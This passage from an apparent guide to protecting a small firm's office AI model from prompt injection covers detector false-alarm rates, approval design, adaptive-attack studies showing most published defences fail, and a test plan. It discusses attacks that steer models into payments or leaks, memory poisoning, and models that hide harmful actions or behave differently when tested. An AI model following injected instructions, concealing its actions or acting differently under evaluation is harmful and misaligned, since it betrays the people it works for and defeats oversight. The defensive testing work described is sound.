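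Hashmi and colleagues recommend also checking the tool call, because their classifier predicted much more accurately whether a call would go to the attacker's chosen recipient, with an F1 score of 0.939 on the second phase. The high score probably reflects how common that outcome was, since a measure that isn't affected by frequency was 0.625, where guessing scores 0.5. The advice is still sound, because ordinary code can check a recipient against the firm's contact list without predicting anything.

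### Why most alarms are false

As with the detector for poisoned tools, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If r is the share of items that are attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of harmless items it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is:

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The best detector in Dash and colleagues' memory tests caught 68 percent of attacks and flagged 1 percent of harmless items. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with those rates would catch 68 attacks in a million items and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

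With the firm's 250 outside items a day, the manager would get 2.5 false alarms daily. The detector would catch a real attack about once every 59 working days, after about 147 false alarms. By then, the manager would probably be dismissing alarms without reading them.

Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would still be only about one in 100 if the detector caught every attack. If the detector instead flagged 0.1 percent of harmless items rather than 1 percent, about one alarm in 16 would be real. The firm should therefore ask a supplier for the false alarm rate on ordinary business email before asking how many attacks the detector catches.

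Checking only the 40 consequential actions reduces the workload. With the same error rates, the manager would get 0.4 false alarms a day, or two a week. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the manager would get about one every six working days.

Alarms about actions are not necessarily more likely to be real. If one hostile item arrived every 40 working days and every attack led to a harmful action, one action in 1,600 would be harmful and, at the original error rates, about one alarm in 25 would be real. If the model resisted 19 attacks in 20, only about one alarm in 470 would be real. But the manager can judge these alarms much faster, because it is easier to recognise a payment they didn't ask for than to tell whether a long email contains a disguised instruction.

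The incoming detector is still worth having if it doesn't interrupt anyone. When it flags an email, the software could open that email in a separate session whose only tool is reading mail. A false alarm would then cause a little inconvenience, but a genuine customer enquiry would still reach the manager.

### What people and classifiers each miss

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

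Those commands were obviously dangerous, which gives an advantage to a classifier, since it doesn't lose accuracy through fatigue. People do better when the decision depends on information the classifier can't access, such as a conversation with a client last week. A classifier can also wrongly classify a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

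The firm could divide its actions as follows:

| Response | When to use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A clear rule forbids the action | Paying an unregistered account; emailing a contract to an address not on the contact list |
| Ask | The action is hard to undo and the manager knows whether it is right | A first quote to a new client; an unusually large order |
| Record | Someone can easily reverse the action and a mistake would do little damage | Editing a file that keeps earlier versions; adding a delivery to the calendar |

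The manager may sometimes need to override a block, for example to send a contract to a new client. To do so, the manager should have to add the address to the contact list first, which takes longer than pressing a button in a hurry. Unanswered requests should expire without approval. Repeated blocks also deserve attention because they may mean an attacker is steering the assistant or a rule is wrong. Auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

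Some products make this division hard to apply. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial assistants in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that users often had to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

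These settings also change. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. A firm that relies on its manager to approve actions should test the setting after each major update. It can ask the assistant to send a harmless email to an outside test address and check that the assistant asks for approval before sending it.

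## Testing whether the defences hold

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, such as those supplied with AgentDojo's simulated tasks. A low attack success rate shows only that the defence stops most attacks on that list. The developers may have trained the model on those attacks or adjusted a filter until it caught them all, and a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again.

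Without any added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's standard attack every time. But a program that kept rewording the attack succeeded in 75 percent of the scenarios, and the median success took 58 tries.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) changed how researchers judge defences. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

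In most of the tests, a program generated an attack, checked how the defended system responded, and revised the most promising versions. The table shows the results for seven defences, each protecting an assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked. The last column covers normal tasks without an attack.

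| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell its sources apart | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Injection detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Injection detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
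| Model Armor | Injection detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Injection detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON both had perfect scores against the standard attack, so a buyer who saw only those results would have considered them equally safe. PIGuard performed best against the adaptive attack, but the assistant completed little more than half as many normal tasks with it as without a defence.

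The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. Attacks on StruQ, another trained defence, always worked. Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret test task, did not stop the team from redirecting the model. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful content from a model, failed 98 and 100 percent of the time, respectively.

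More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The program broke 69 percent of them, while the contestants together broke all 29. A firm that tests only with automated tools can therefore miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

The tests favoured the attackers because their program had access to a detector's confidence about each attempt, which an outsider emailing the fit-out firm would not have. But keeping the defence's workings secret gave limited protection. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 percent of the time with it.

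The defences that failed in the study by Nasr and colleagues all depended on a model or a classifier responding correctly to hostile text, so the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. They left out CaMeL and tool filters, which fix the plan before the model reads any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and about 3 percent (8,648) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant took a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer.

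All 13 models failed at least sometimes. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that succeeded, was 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 percent for Kimi K2 and 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate than Kimi K2 even though the two scored nearly the same on a hard science test, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

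Despite the low success rates, participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so attackers didn't run out of ideas.

Attacks also worked on models they weren't written for. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. One successful attack can therefore threaten firms that use different models.

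Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have one chance to work. Participants saw the conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. The organisers also asked the model providers to switch off separate filters. The fit-out firm's attackers would know much less, and its assistant would have more protection. But participants couldn't build up an attack over several messages, as a real attacker can.

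### How to read a result

Several results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, are easy to misread. A system card is a developer's own account of how it tested a model. This one includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,130 attacks made in its competitions, chosen because they worked on several models.

One attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. If attempts were independent and each had probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

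1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.002 and k = 15, the formula gives about 3.0 percent, somewhat more than the measured figure. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Single attacks on it succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, which would give 38 percent over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20 percent. Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula predicts because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard.

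In Anthropic's browser test, an attack's success depended on the scenario. The test had 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 126 scenarios (98 percent), but this happened in only 81. About half of the attempts in those 81 scenarios succeeded, and none did in the other 48.

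The test of assistants that control a computer through its screen gave a more extreme result. Opus 5 failed in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about once in every 13 attempts in that scenario and never in the others, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any one scenario. A buyer should ask for both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any did, and then ask what those scenarios have in common.

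### What zero failures can prove

Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 11 of the browser test's 129 scenarios. With auto mode, which checks incoming text and outgoing actions, it failed in none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* noted that this result holds only with auto mode on.

A perfect score on 129 scenarios is still compatible with some failures. Suppose a share p of all scenarios like these could be broken within ten attempts. The chance that a random sample of 129 would contain none of them is (1 − p)^129. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives:

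p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

So the 95 percent upper bound is about 2.3 percent of such scenarios. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do mentally.

It would be wrong to calculate the bound from the 1,290 attempts instead, which would make it ten times lower. Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts at one scenario give much less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios.

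The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic says in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it generated the browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July test used attacks of the same origin, nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The zero is a good result, but it doesn't measure how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had studied it.

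### Why the same model gets different scores

The card for Fable 5.1 also gives new figures for Opus 5. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark rose from 2.0 percent in July to 4.8 percent after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Figures from different versions of a benchmark therefore can't show whether one model is safer than another.

The table compares three models from the later card. The coding test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The detector looks for injections in tool results.

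| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken | Coding scenarios broken with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the benchmark, while Opus 5 did best of the three in the coding test. That second difference is larger when measured by attempt, with failure rates of 9.3 percent for Fable 5.1 and 2.7 percent for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's highest failure rate on the benchmark was 4.1 percent within 15 attempts, for controlling a computer through its screen. Its failure rate was 0.3 percent for coding and zero for tool use, the category closest to the fit-out firm's work.

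Part of the explanation may be that another model sometimes answers. When Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests block a request, the older Opus 4.8 can take over. This happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark. It made no measurable difference to the success rate there, but Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may work particularly well against Opus 4.8. A firm should ask its supplier which models can answer and test all of them.

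The published figures can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the model to write out its reasoning before acting.

### Outside tests of newer models

Companies that sell models have an interest in good results, so it helps to compare their figures with someone else's. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models released up to November 2026. PromptArmor sells security services and has the opposite interest, because firms are more likely to buy protection if models look vulnerable. *FrontierBreach* takes professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, from an existing benchmark and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor's researchers found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

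The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, with PromptArmor's 95 percent margins.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
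| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

These percentages all match counts out of 210, which would mean that Gemini 4 Carbon failed 5 times, Gemini 4 Argon 9 times and Fable 5.2 21 times. The difference between Carbon and Argon could easily be chance, but the difference between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is much harder to explain that way. If the 210 results include repeated runs of the same scenario, the true margins of error are wider than the ones shown, because runs of the same scenario tend to fail together.

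Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both look worse here than in Anthropic's figures. The two tests used different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts, so the difference doesn't mean that either company's numbers are wrong. In both tests, Opus 5 was considerably harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a firm choosing a model can rely on that result more than on either percentage.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 resists injection less well than Fable 5.1, which isn't on PromptArmor's list. The evidence for a decline is weak. Fable 5.1 clearly beat Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, while Fable 5.2 only equalled Opus 5 on FrontierBreach, but the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 changed between two of Gray Swan's own tests. A firm switching versions should run the same scenarios on both. The same applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, since PromptArmor's list has only the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

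Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. The audit covered general behaviour, not injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The fit-out firm can reduce the problem by basing its test emails and files on its own past paperwork.

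### A test plan for the office assistant

No published figure covers the firm's combination of model, tools and rules, so the firm has to test that combination itself. The tests should use a copy of the assistant with a test mailbox, invented clients and a payment account that can't move real money.

Testing should start with the fixed rules, which take the least effort to check. The tester should send each forbidden call, such as the £1 payment to an unregistered account, straight to the software. If the calls went through the model, a cautious model might refuse them all, and the tester would not find out if a rule was broken.

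| Part of the test | Amount | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls sent directly | At least one for every rule | The software carries out the call |
| Attack scenarios | 60, with 12 for each of the five open pairs | The attacker's goal is reached in the test accounts |
| Attempts at each scenario | 10, each revised after the last one failed | Any one attempt works |
| Ordinary tasks | 60, run with and without the defences | The task is unfinished or wrong |

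The five pairs are the ones that the limits on the firm's four routine tasks still allow, such as an outside email leading to a payment. The 12 scenarios for each pair should differ in what the manager asks for, where the hostile text appears and what the attacker wants. At two minutes each, 600 attempts take 20 hours.

If none of the 60 scenarios fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for similar scenarios is about 5 percent. Getting it below 1 percent would take 299 scenarios without a failure, which is probably too many for a firm of 40 people. The firm would do better to put the extra effort into the pairs that involve payments and confidential files.

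The tester needs to know how the defences work and see which tool calls they block. If its own staff lack the skill, the firm could hire someone for a few days. Ready-made attacks are a poor substitute for a skilled tester. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on the model Qwen, but they chose ones that hadn't worked on any of the closed commercial models. An assistant built on one of those models would probably resist them.

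The tester should judge whether an attack succeeded by checking what happened in the accounts, such as whether the test mailbox sent a contract or a bank detail changed. The assistant's answer may hide the attack, and Nasr and colleagues found that models used as graders can be fooled too. The tester should also record web requests from the computer that displays the answers, or the assistant would appear to pass despite a leak like EchoLeak.

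The ordinary tasks matter just as much, since an assistant that does nothing would pass every attack scenario. The firm should run the same tasks with and without the defences and see which results changed. A fall from 54 completed tasks to 48 could be chance if the two runs used different tasks. If they used the same tasks, and six that used to work now fail while none has improved, the fall is probably not chance. The tester should also count how often the assistant interrupted the manager.

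The firm should fix the weakness behind any successful attack, even if the overall success rate is low. The tester should then reword the attack and try similar scenarios, because a fix may block only the original wording. The firm should keep every attack that has worked and run it again in later tests, alongside new ones.

The firm should retest whenever the model, a tool, a permission or the standing instructions change. A new model can make a large difference in either direction. Grok's rate on FrontierBreach fell from 91 to 33 percent between versions 4.5 and 4.7. But in Anthropic's July browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in 29.7 percent of attempts and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 0.9 percent, so switching from Sonnet 5 to the more powerful Mythos 5 would have made the assistant far easier to hijack. Even if the firm changes nothing, it should repeat the test every few months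 with new attacks, because the supplier may have made changes.

### What these tests leave out

Most injection tests end when the session ends, so they miss attacks in which a saved false note causes harm weeks later. A model's injection score doesn't cover these attacks either, because the software around the model also matters, as it did with OpenClaw and Hermes. The firm can add two-session tests. In the first session, the assistant reads a hostile email. In the second, which starts fresh, the manager makes a request that a false note could affect. The tester should check the saved notes after the first session and the assistant's actions after the second.

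Poisoned training data is much harder to test for, because the firm's test scenarios almost certainly won't contain a backdoor's trigger. Sending forbidden calls directly is still useful, since a rule that blocks payments to unregistered accounts works the same way whether an email or a backdoor caused the request.

The tests also leave out the people who use the assistant. A phishing notice in a summary may cause no tool call, so a tester who looks only at actions will record a pass. The firm can include the manager by placing a few harmful approval requests among ordinary ones in the test system and counting how many the manager approves. The manager should agree to this in advance without knowing when it will happen. A few requests can't give a reliable approval rate, but they can show whether the approval screen contains what the manager needs to spot a harmful request.
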